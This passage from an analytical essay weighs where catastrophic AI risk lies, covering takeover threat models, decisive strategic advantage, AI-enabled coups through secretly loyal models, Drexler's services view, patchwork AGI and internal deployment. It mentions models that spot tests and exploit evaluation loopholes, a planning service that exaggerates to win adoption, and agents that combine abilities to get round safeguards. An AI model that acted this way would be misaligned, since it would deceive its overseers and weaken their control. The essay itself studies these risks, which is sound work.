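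A power grid is a less convincing example. A faulty control model might black out a large region, but it would not resist being disconnected, and engineers could then restore power by other means. The blackout would become a catastrophe only if it lasted far longer, perhaps because the model had damaged equipment that took months to replace. A general agent with the goal of keeping the power off could interfere with repairs. A missile launch is different because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a model that caused a launch could do irreversible harm even if it could not resist being disconnected.

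The risk depends on how many models can trigger something irreversible on a huge scale before a person can step in, and few positions give a model that much authority.

### Definitions of the frontier

Some definitions of frontier AI can include specialised models. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents and robots that developers build on them. They say that such a system typically has a broadly capable model at its core, so specialised models are not their main concern. They also say that the boundary of the frontier shifts with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment, which is close to the point about authority. Their report excludes military uses, so it would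 not cover missile warning. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, uses "frontier AI" only for general-purpose systems.

If a leading protein-design tool counts as a frontier system, any catastrophe it causes adds to the frontier's share of the risk. But it is then much harder to argue that only a few developers are at the frontier, since the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index come from 24 countries and many such tools need only modest computing power, according to Zakaria. Reserving "frontier" for general systems avoids this problem and makes the biological tools a possible exception to premise 2.

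The premise that narrow models can't cause a catastrophe on their own is too strong. It is more defensible to say that they can't plausibly take control away from people, and that nearly all of them couldn't cause mass death. The exceptions to the second claim are specialised models that give skilled people a new way to kill on a vast scale, models with authority over something that can already kill on that scale, and, much less plausibly, thousands of lesser models that fail together.

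## Whether one general system could be enough

Premise 3 is that a single, sufficiently capable general system could cause a catastrophe. A developer can run the same weights on thousands of computers at once and have the copies divide a job among themselves. What a single system could do therefore depends on whether the copies count as one system or many.

### What counts as one system

A good example is OpenAI's solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at the same time found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 had run from start to finish,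 they would have worked 880,000 hours, about a century of nonstop work. The true figure is probably lower, since OpenAI moved agents from other problems during the run.

That was about 10,000 systems if we count copies, at least three if we count models, and one if we count organisations. There were at least three models because OpenAI replaced its internal model with a further trained version partway through, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

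If every copy counted as a separate system, premise 3 would fail trivially, because no large project would be the work of one system. Counting by organisation would be too broad, because a company's chatbot, research agents and spam filter would count as one system even if they had little to do with one another. Counting by weights is better, because copies of a model share its abilities and flaws, but they need not share an aim. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can, so copies of one model worked towards opposite results. Copies of an open-weight model that thousands of strangers run for their own purposes have no common aim.

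It makes most sense to count agents as one system when they run on one model, or on successive versions of it, and work towards the same goal. A company or a thief who has copied the weights may set that goal, or the model may have picked it up in training.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how many systems it involves. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down "a model", while the one in the International AI Safety Report covers "one or more general-purpose AI systems". Ten thousand runaway copies of one model would fit both definitions. Ten rival companies' systems slipping out of control together would also fit the report's definition, but would not show that one of them was enough.

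The number of copies that someone can run also depends on money. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Someone who stole the weights would still need computers to run the copies.

### From a lead to world domination

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe depends on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks the argument into propositions in order to attack it. Slightly simplified, and with the assumptions each step needs, the argument is as follows.

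1. An intelligent system tries to make itself more intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. This assumes that the system pursues goals over long periods and has the means to alter itself.
2. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, so its intelligence grows faster and faster. This assumes that improvements don't become harder to find more quickly than the system becomes better at finding them.
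3. The system gets so far ahead that it could dominate the world. This assumes that rivals can't copy it or catch up in time, and that intelligence converts into control over factories, money and armies.
4. It uses that position to pursue its goals, and humanity is ruined. This assumes that the goals conflict with human survival.

Benthall focuses on step 2 and argues that a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, because accuracy also depends on data. For step 4, Bostrom relies on the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells an illustration credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. The machine comes into conflict with people because they occupy land and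 use energy that it could use, not because it is hostile to them.

Step 3 requires an enormous lead. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, includes an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A developer that spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same total of $10 trillion.

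Another participant objected that a system needn't outproduce everyone if it can rob them or defeat their armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would use force against a firm that had grown too powerful, by confiscating its assets.

The historical precedents raised in the same discussion are less helpful than they first appear. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, but they owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI system could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war. Another participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and industry to Germany. Grace pointed out that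 the United States was already a large part of the world, so the case is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

But premise 3 doesn't require domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. Suppose an AI system released a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people, and then lost its own computers when the power grid failed. It would have caused a catastrophe without ever dominating anything. So doubts about step 3, though good reasons to doubt an AI empire, are weaker reasons to doubt premise 3.

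### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* has fewer steps. They argue that developers can't choose precisely what goals an AI system gets from training, and that a sufficiently intelligent system will end up with goals of its own that bring it into conflict with people. According to the publisher's description of the book, "the contest wouldn't even be close". Their case depends less than Bostrom's on runaway self-improvement, because they think that fast, coordinated copies of a merely genius-level AI would already outcompete humanity.

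Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its developers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The third question matters a lot because if weaker systems go wrong in the same way but do less damage, developers may learn how to prevent the failure before it can kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that these warnings won't come, or that people won't learn enough from them.

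Recent evidence partly supports that assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A developer may therefore learn less from testing a weaker system than the results suggest. But this evidence falls well short of showing that developers will miss every warning.

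An AI system also doesn't have to be superhuman to pose a catastrophic risk if there are enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that a huge population of human-level AI agents should worry people as much as an equally large population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The Navier–Stokes group was far smaller, with about one agent for every 800,000 people on Earth, but it showed that thousands of copies can work together on one intellectual problem for days. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because agents can check a proof on a computer, whereas a plan to defeat humanity would have to work the first time against people trying to stop it.

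The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Such wide disagreement makes the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unjustified. It weakens premise 3 much less, because that premise is only that one system could be enough.

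### A small group in command of the system

In the two previous cases, the system pursues goals that nobody intended. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a danger from systems that do exactly as they are told. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse to take part. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

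Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could happen. A head of government or a company's chief executive might have AI systems built to obey him or her personally, even when the orders are illegal. Someone inside a developer might secretly train a model to serve one person, and that hidden loyalty might remain after the army adopts the model. Or a few people might have sole use of a system that far surpasses everyone else in planning, hacking or weapons design. The hidden loyalty is the clearest case of one system being enough, because every copy of the model would have it. If the army, the police and the tax office all ran on the same weights, tampering with them once would affect all three.

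These plots require assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not. The systems must be reliable enough to replace people in an emergency, without any rehearsal. They must stay obedient to the plotters after the coup. And nobody else must be able to discover the tampering, switch the systems off or turn equally good ones against them. But the plots don't require an AI system to develop strange goals, since the motive is an old human one.

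A coup in one country would not normally be a catastrophe on the definition used here. It would not be loss of control either, because some people could still direct the AI. It would become a catastrophe if it led to mass killing or the collapse of society, or if the plotters later lost control of the systems that kept them in power. Many people would also count a permanent global dictatorship as a catastrophe, a reasonable view that would make premise 3 easier to defend.

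### Other systems of similar strength

All three arguments look weaker in a world with several advanced AI systems, alert governments and well-equipped defenders. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might overwhelm anyone who had only today's AI but gain no decisive advantage over a competitor slightly behind it. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), even a system that could hack into a rival's computers would need some time to gain full control of them, during which the rival could respond.

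States might also act before anyone's lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would have reason not to try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* mentions missile strikes on data centres as an extreme form of sabotage. This deterrence works only if rivals know about the project in time, and a system that never leaves its developer's computers is harder to watch than a product on sale.

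Counterweights also protect better against conquest than against mass death. A government with an equally capable AI system might stop a rival from taking over its army, but it couldn't undo the release of a pathogen. It could speed up the search for a vaccine, which might save many millions of lives, provided that defence can keep pace with attack. And if the defenders' systems run on the same model as the attacker's, or have the same weakness, they may fail when people need them.

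Even a balance among many AI systems might not favour people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world that one dominant AI controls with one in which many AIs compete and cooperate fairly stably. It suggests that the number of AIs in the second world might grow rapidly as systems copied themselves. Their rivalry could prevent any of them from ruling but still leave humans with very little influence.

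### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about whether one system could get far enough ahead to escape these counterweights. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they began in blog posts in 2008 and met for a live debate in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", within weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected many people to build on one another's inventions over decades, much as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

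Hanson's central idea is "lumpiness", which *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) explains as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than slowly and steadily. If progress so far consists of 1,000 equally valuable ideas and one project has ten more that it keeps secret, that project is about 1% ahead. If instead a single new idea is worth as much as the first thousand combined, the project that finds it doubles in ability at once. Hanson claims that innovation in most fields looks like the first case, so a small project is very unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

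Yudkowsky replied that intelligence may be an exception. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet humans have transformed the planet and chimpanzees have not. A modest change in design can therefore produce a huge change in what a mind can do. He later cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, as strong evidence against Hanson's view that AI must slowly duplicate the accumulated work of civilisation. Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big gain, like one large earthquake, should barely change estimates of how often such events occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

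Hanson is right that one case proves little, and AlphaZero is also weak evidence because board games have fixed rules and instant feedback, which most real-world tasks lack. His own record is mixed, since in 2019 he told Bergal that human-level AI was a century or more away, which now looks far too long. That error doesn't refute his view that AI progress won't be lumpy, because AI could arrive early and still improve in small steps at several companies.

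The Navier–Stokes episode doesn't clearly support either side. OpenAI describes a "step change" in its internal model's performance, which sounds like a sudden large advance. But when the company later contacted an Anthropic employee and a mathematician at New York University, it learned that they had already solved a closely related problem.

A large lead may also be possible without a lump. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If ability, on some measure, doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time for both shrinks to two weeks, six months amounts to 13 doublings and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project can gain a decisive lead even if progress is continuous. *The three main doctrines on the future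 of AI* (2025) reports that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress becomes very rapid. The leader would still have only six months to act before its rival reached the same point, and less if the rival stole its methods.

Nobody has settled how long such a lead would last. According to RAND, rivals usually erode an early economic advantage through imitation and investment, but advanced AI might let the leader entrench itself. RAND also observes that the debate often rests on competing intuitions. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think a runaway lead is unlikely, but it can't rule one out. A catastrophe that doesn't require domination may also not require much of a lead.

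Hanson's later paper *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to Eric Drexler, distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Even if progress is gradual, one AI system might still do a very wide range of work because splitting it up would be inefficient. Hanson compared this with Marx's expectation that one giant monopolist would end up running each industry. Most economists today think that unregulated firms would not grow so large, because beyond a certain point it is cheaper to buy from specialists than to do everything in-house. Hanson quotes and disputes critics of Drexler's picture of AI as many specialised services. They had argued that many complex jobs don't divide easily, and that a single system trained on a whole job usually beats one assembled from pieces. General models have since taken over much of the work once done by separate programs for translation, summarising and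 coding, which favours the critics on this point. But the 10,000 agents show that a general model can itself operate as an organisation with a division of labour.

### Catastrophe without a decisive system

Some researchers argue that a catastrophe might not need a single system capable of causing it alone. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event caused by an extremely powerful AI, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

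Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have become entry points for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts turn into wars. The earlier problems have left society too weak to recover from a blackout it might otherwise have survived.

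Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis would spread, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Her scenario also ends with an attack on three continents at once, which might require a very capable system. Part of the risk could then still lie with frontier systems, even though the earlier damage had many sources.

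Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden shock either. They observe that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so firms have to attract human workers and please human customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens without wages have less money with which to influence anything.

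Competition drives the process because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. The companies that gain use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Either outcome can happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does just what its owner wants.

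Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Both include feedback that makes matters worse, such as wealth buying political influence, but in his view they leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs can strike, vote, riot or demand bans. This is a strong criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends, though Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that such resistance loses force once the economy and the army no longer need the people resisting. Jedlička still thinks that conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself become the most serious disruption.

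These accounts don't refute premise 3, because the possibility of a slow catastrophe doesn't rule out a fast one. But they weaken the conclusion that nearly all the risk lies with a few frontier systems. In the gradual scenario, the harm comes from millions of decisions to use AI in place of people, and a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to replace a clerk or a manager. If the leading systems disappeared, employers could still replace people with older general models, though more slowly and in fewer jobs. Frontier developers would still bear some responsibility, since the cheap model an office uses this year may derive from the leading model of a few years ago.

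These arguments do little to restore the importance of narrow models. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to more complex work. They fear systems that can do nearly all cognitive work, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to. Narrow models play a larger part in Kasirzadeh's scenario, since trading programs can destabilise markets and surveillance software can erode trust, but she relies mainly on general assistants and agents that have spread into almost every part of life.

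## The services view: advanced AI without a single agent

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI system that pursues goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that even superhuman AI need not take that form. He describes a world in which AI can do every intellectual task better than people can, but no single system does them all. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". AI that can do any intellectual task a person can is usually called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Drexler uses "comprehensive" instead of "general" because "AGI" makes most people think of a single agent.

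### Products with limited tasks

Drexler starts from the way companies develop AI. Engineers train a model, test it, release it and use what they learn from customers to build the next version. The product doesn't have to improve itself. A translation program, for example, gains nothing from knowing how to design translation programs. Each service does a defined task with limited time and resources. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

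Drexler accepts that an AI system with a long-term goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any such goal. But using extra resources counts against a service that has a deadline and a budget. Training that improves the service should also remove whatever doesn't help with the task, so the parts of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is true only if developers measure the right thing. Models can exploit loopholes in evaluations, so limiting a model's task doesn't guarantee that it will use acceptable methods.

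The collection as a whole is general because some of its services develop new ones. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can.

Some of the products are agents, such as self-driving cars, but a car doesn't learn to drive by itself. The manufacturer gathers data from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally and sends it to every car. A fleet of *N* cars gains experience *N* times as fast as a single car would, and each car's share of the training cost is 1/*N*. If engineers correct every new fault as soon as one car runs into it, the chance that any given car is the one to run into a particular fault is at most 1/*N*, or one in 100,000 for a fleet of 100,000 cars. But all the cars also share the same undiscovered faults.

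### A cancer drug, step by step

Soares once described a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments because its goal doesn't forbid it. Drexler replies that nobody would need to hand over cancer research as a single task. For one drug, his approach might work as follows.

1. Several planning services, developed separately, each propose a way to attack a type of tumour. Other services look for flaws in the proposals and estimate the costs and the risks to patients.
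2. A funding committee reads the proposals and the criticisms, and chooses one.
3. A design service generates thousands of molecules, simulates their effects and keeps those that best meet the committee's requirements.
4. A review board decides whether to allow animal tests. Laboratory services carry out the tests it approves, within a fixed budget, and report the results.
5. Regulators and doctors decide whether to try the drug in patients, who decide whether to take part. Monitoring services watch for side effects, and developers use the results to improve the design service.

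None of these services has the goal of ending cancer, so none has a reason to steal a laboratory. The human decisions add little delay, because the law already requires most of them in medicine.

A planning service might still mislead the committee. Suppose a plan would be worth 100 if adopted, and the committee has a 50% chance of adopting it after an honest description. If developers reward the service for actual results, its expected reward is 50. It can raise that to 90 by exaggerating enough to make the chance of adoption 90%. Drexler proposes scoring the plan on how well it would work if adopted. The score is then 100 either way, so exaggerating doesn't raise it. He concedes that customers may instead buy the service that tells them what they want to hear.

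### What the view attacks

Drexler accepts premise 3, that a single general system could cause a catastrophe, and agrees that a self-modifying agent with broad goals could threaten human survival. But he rejects the assumption, often made alongside this premise, that superhuman general capability requires a single goal-directed agent. If a collection of services can have the same capability, the risk depends on how people combine the services and who directs them. A would-be dictator could ask one service for a plan to seize power and another for the weapons, and both might work as their developers intended.

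This also casts doubt on premise 2, that narrow models can't cause a catastrophe on their own, because each service could be narrow while the collection as a whole was general. The premise still holds if the collection counts as a general system, but the narrow models then matter as parts of that system. Premise 3 requires a shared model as well as a shared goal, so services that run on different models don't form one system in the sense it needs. If such a collection caused a catastrophe, that would add to *R*, the risk from everything other than frontier systems, unless the collection included a frontier model.

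The number of services matters too, because the number of possible combinations grows faster. A regulator could test 1,000 services individually with 1,000 tests, but those services form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or four. Drexler warns that interacting services could begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he calls for research on how to avoid this. The 2026 paper *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* describes the same danger as an accidental "super-agent". In its example, agents with individually harmless abilities combine them to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

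In other respects Drexler is close to the people he criticises. He expects AI services to automate AI research, and thinks this could make progress very fast. He writes that if the leading developer kept its tools to itself, it could get far ahead of its rivals. A few companies could then hold most of the dangerous capability even if none of them built a unified agent. He also expects someone to build such an agent "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to.

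Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, after GPT-4's release, and wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge relatively easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He said he had meant to add to existing worries about agents, not to dismiss them. The services view is therefore a much better argument for considering other dangers as well than for dismissing the danger from agents.

### Whether one agent would do better

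After discussing the report with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. People also use much the same mental abilities for most of their work, so building those abilities once may be more efficient than rebuilding them for every service. Ngo allowed that an advanced system might contain separate modules, but he doubted that people could specify or even understand the best way to divide it. Drexler's approach relies on each service having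 a known task.

Drexler thought that a single agent only appears simple. Any system that designs aircraft has to turn a customer's wishes into specifications, generate designs and test them, whether those functions are in separate programs or in one. He doubted that training one system on conversation, driving and AI research would work better than training a system for each, because at the time even skills learned in one video game transferred poorly to another.

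Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) offers an analogy in Drexler's favour. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers did better by building the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. The smartphone is a good counterexample, because it replaced the camera, the map and the music player once they could all share one processor and screen. Large language models turned out to be more like smartphones, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this had significantly weakened his argument, though not decisively.

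Alexander also asked whether intelligence can be separated from agency. People decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and an AI system that couldn't make such choices might fall behind one that could. Today's research agents do choose their own searches and tools, which suggests that he was right to worry. But choosing the next search is very different from having lasting goals, and Drexler's argument requires only that advanced AI can work without lasting goals.

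Even if AI services outcompete single agents, someone or something has to combine them. An overseer service that could assign any task to any other service would need broad knowledge and the ability to follow long plans. Ngo argues that if the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He guesses that Drexler would want to build the overseer from limited services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete.

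Companies may also remove people from decision-making. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice only slows decisions down, and the company could end up with an AI system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

In the report, Drexler was more optimistic about people at the top. Missile defence and high-speed trading may be too fast for human decisions, but strategy is usually slow. American nuclear planners spent decades on a strategy that allows for a response within minutes. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry can make "a quick, gut choice". Leaders could therefore keep their authority without losing much time. But that authority might mean little, because a leader who picks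 by instinct from options written by AI services has little control over what those options are.

### One agent in a world of services

A safe collection of services doesn't stop somebody else from building an agent. Drexler answers that the agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman AI that defenders could use. The agent in Bostrom's scenarios has "superpowers", such as an unmatched ability to hack or plan, but it would have no such advantage if the defenders' services were just as capable.

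In Drexler's proposal, defenders would start preparing before any such agent existed. Some services would invent attacks and others would design protections against them, in simulations that favoured the attacker. Governments would then put the protections in place with far more equipment and computing power than the tests suggested they needed. They would also monitor what potential attackers could do physically, for example whether anyone was assembling the means to make weapons, and step in if the danger grew. Such monitoring would be seriously intrusive, and Drexler leaves open how to make it acceptable.

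This plan needs time. After Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of the report in 2019, a participant in the discussion that followed questioned whether there would be any. The participant argued that as soon as powerful services exist, someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give both internet access and have something very like an agent. Shah replied that the planner might think for an hour and then stop, so neither part would have a lasting goal or a reason to protect itself. The participant pointed out that the plan itself could include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah accepted this, but thought the danger would be easier to deal with in a plan than in an opaque agent, because people could read the plan first. He also accepted that the report's arguments about timing weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

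The critic has the stronger argument. Reading the plan protects only the people who do it, and a builder in a hurry can skip that step. Drexler had expected general agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not, which would have given defenders a head start. But language models made agents much easier to build, as he conceded in 2023, and there has been no period with superhuman services of every kind and no general agents.

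Defence could still work without a head start if the defenders had more and better AI than the attacker. But they would then want the most capable models available, and so would depend on the few frontier developers whose systems they might have to guard against.

### How the predictions turned out

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many AI systems in different roles, with no single dominant machine | Held: developers have shared over 3 million models on the Hugging Face Hub alone |
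| Systems with several components would do complex work | Held: general models call search engines, code tools and specialised models |
| Large numbers of agents would share centrally trained software | Held: thousands of copies of one model can work on the same problem |
| AI would do a growing share of AI research | Held |
| Developers would usually train different systems for different tasks | Mostly failed: they adapt one general model to many tasks |
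| General agents would offer little that services didn't, so the incentive to build them would be weak | Mostly failed: leading companies build and sell general agents |

Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean a system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. The agents on sale today mostly do limited jobs for a customer, so he can fairly call many of them services. His prediction about incentives seems less accurate than his account of how people use the products.

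The most important thing Drexler missed was the foundation model, a large general model that developers train once and then adapt cheaply. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique from more than four years after the report, uses invented figures to show why this matters. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion, and companies work through them slowly. A general model might instead cost $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion. Automation could then spread through the economy very quickly, even if no single agent took over.

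Training costs on this scale also leave room for only a few firms. The critique argues that a developer whose model used a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Most of the important services would then derive from a handful of models and could inherit their flaws. This outcome is much closer to the concentration claim than the one Drexler's report describes. The critique adds that a small number of developers might be easier to control, which could roughly offset the extra danger.

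Drexler views the same developments more favourably. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent overview of his work, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and takes the spread of systems with many components as confirmation. In a June 2025 essay in his series *AI Prospects*, he writes that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". That describes current systems well. In one arrangement that *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends, a large general model acts as the head of a laboratory, dividing up the project, giving the pieces to agents that write code, review the literature or analyse data, and combining their results.

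But the system depends more on the general model than on any specialist. If the agent that analyses data fails, the general model can find another or write the analysis itself, whereas the specialists receive no instructions if the general model fails. The system's ability to pursue a broad aim therefore lies mostly in one component, which is often a frontier system.

Relying on a few models also weakens the safeguard Drexler trusts most. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI systems are unlikely to conspire if some compete to make proposals while others look for faults and monitor the work. If three critics each miss one dangerous plan in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. But if they run on the same model and always miss the same plans, three critics are no better than one. Kim and colleagues found that real models share many of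 their errors, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

### General intelligence by accident

Drexler's services are mostly the result of deliberate design. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what might happen if companies connected their agents without anyone planning the whole. It suggests that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself.

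Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes on the job but can't do it alone. It asks agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue and profit figures, and agent D to write and run code that finds the trends. Agent A then turns the results into a summary. Together the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. With enough agents and a way for them to find one another, the same process might cover nearly everything people do.

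Cost is the main reason to expect a patchwork of agents. A frontier model is needlessly expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Common standards already let agents from different companies exchange requests and use one another's tools. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and the patchwork will take longer to form. Tomašev and colleagues say the network could also include people, whom the agents might hire for physical work or expert judgement while keeping control of the overall aim.

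Unlike a single model, a patchwork has no release date before which a company could test it. It could develop gradually, or suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor groups of agents for the ability to solve a wide range of problems that no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They would also confine agents to controlled markets, cut off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people checking important actions before they took effect. It would be hard to persuade companies to accept this, since much of an agent's commercial value comes from the access these controls would remove.

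*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the worry about testing with a mathematical model. In the model, better routing of messages or less noise between agents can turn a loose crowd into a coordinated group even if no agent improves, so tests of individual agents miss the change. But below a certain level of ability, no amount of coordination helps, and "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". The model is abstract, and nobody has shown whether real agents are above or below that level.

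If the threshold is real, a patchwork of simple narrow models is unlikely to become dangerous, however many models it contains. A patchwork of fairly capable general models could more plausibly become dangerous. Those models need not be at the frontier, so the patchwork would be a source of risk that the concentration claim leaves out.

A single model may reach general intelligence before a patchwork does. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. By November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete some tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. As single models become more capable, a patchwork is less necessary to fill the gaps in their abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to a later stage, in which each agent already has general intelligence and superintelligence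 comes from large numbers of them working together, perhaps as fully automated corporations.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the agents in a group may all be copies of one base model, which would make them easier to coordinate. If that is a frontier model, the group's risk still comes from a frontier system. To test how much a group of different models depends on frontier models, researchers could replace its most capable model with one from a year or two earlier and see what the group could still do.

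## Whether a system that is never released can do wide harm

According to premise 4, a general system could cause a catastrophe even if its developer never released it. Many developers' safety policies have concentrated on testing a model shortly before its public release, much as carmakers crash-test a new car. That makes sense if the main danger is to customers or from them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluator METR in January 2025, argues that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public just by possessing it or using it internally. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions long before they have a product, and METR thinks AI developers should too.

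Three months later, Stix and colleagues made a similar case in their report on internal deployment. A company may give its internal systems wider permissions and fewer safeguards than the versions it sells. Its staff have privileged access and can apply the systems to its most valuable work. Competition may also lead companies to sell less of their best technology, so some systems could only ever be used in-house. But outsiders knew very little at the time about how companies used AI internally. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies applied their systems with minimal scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

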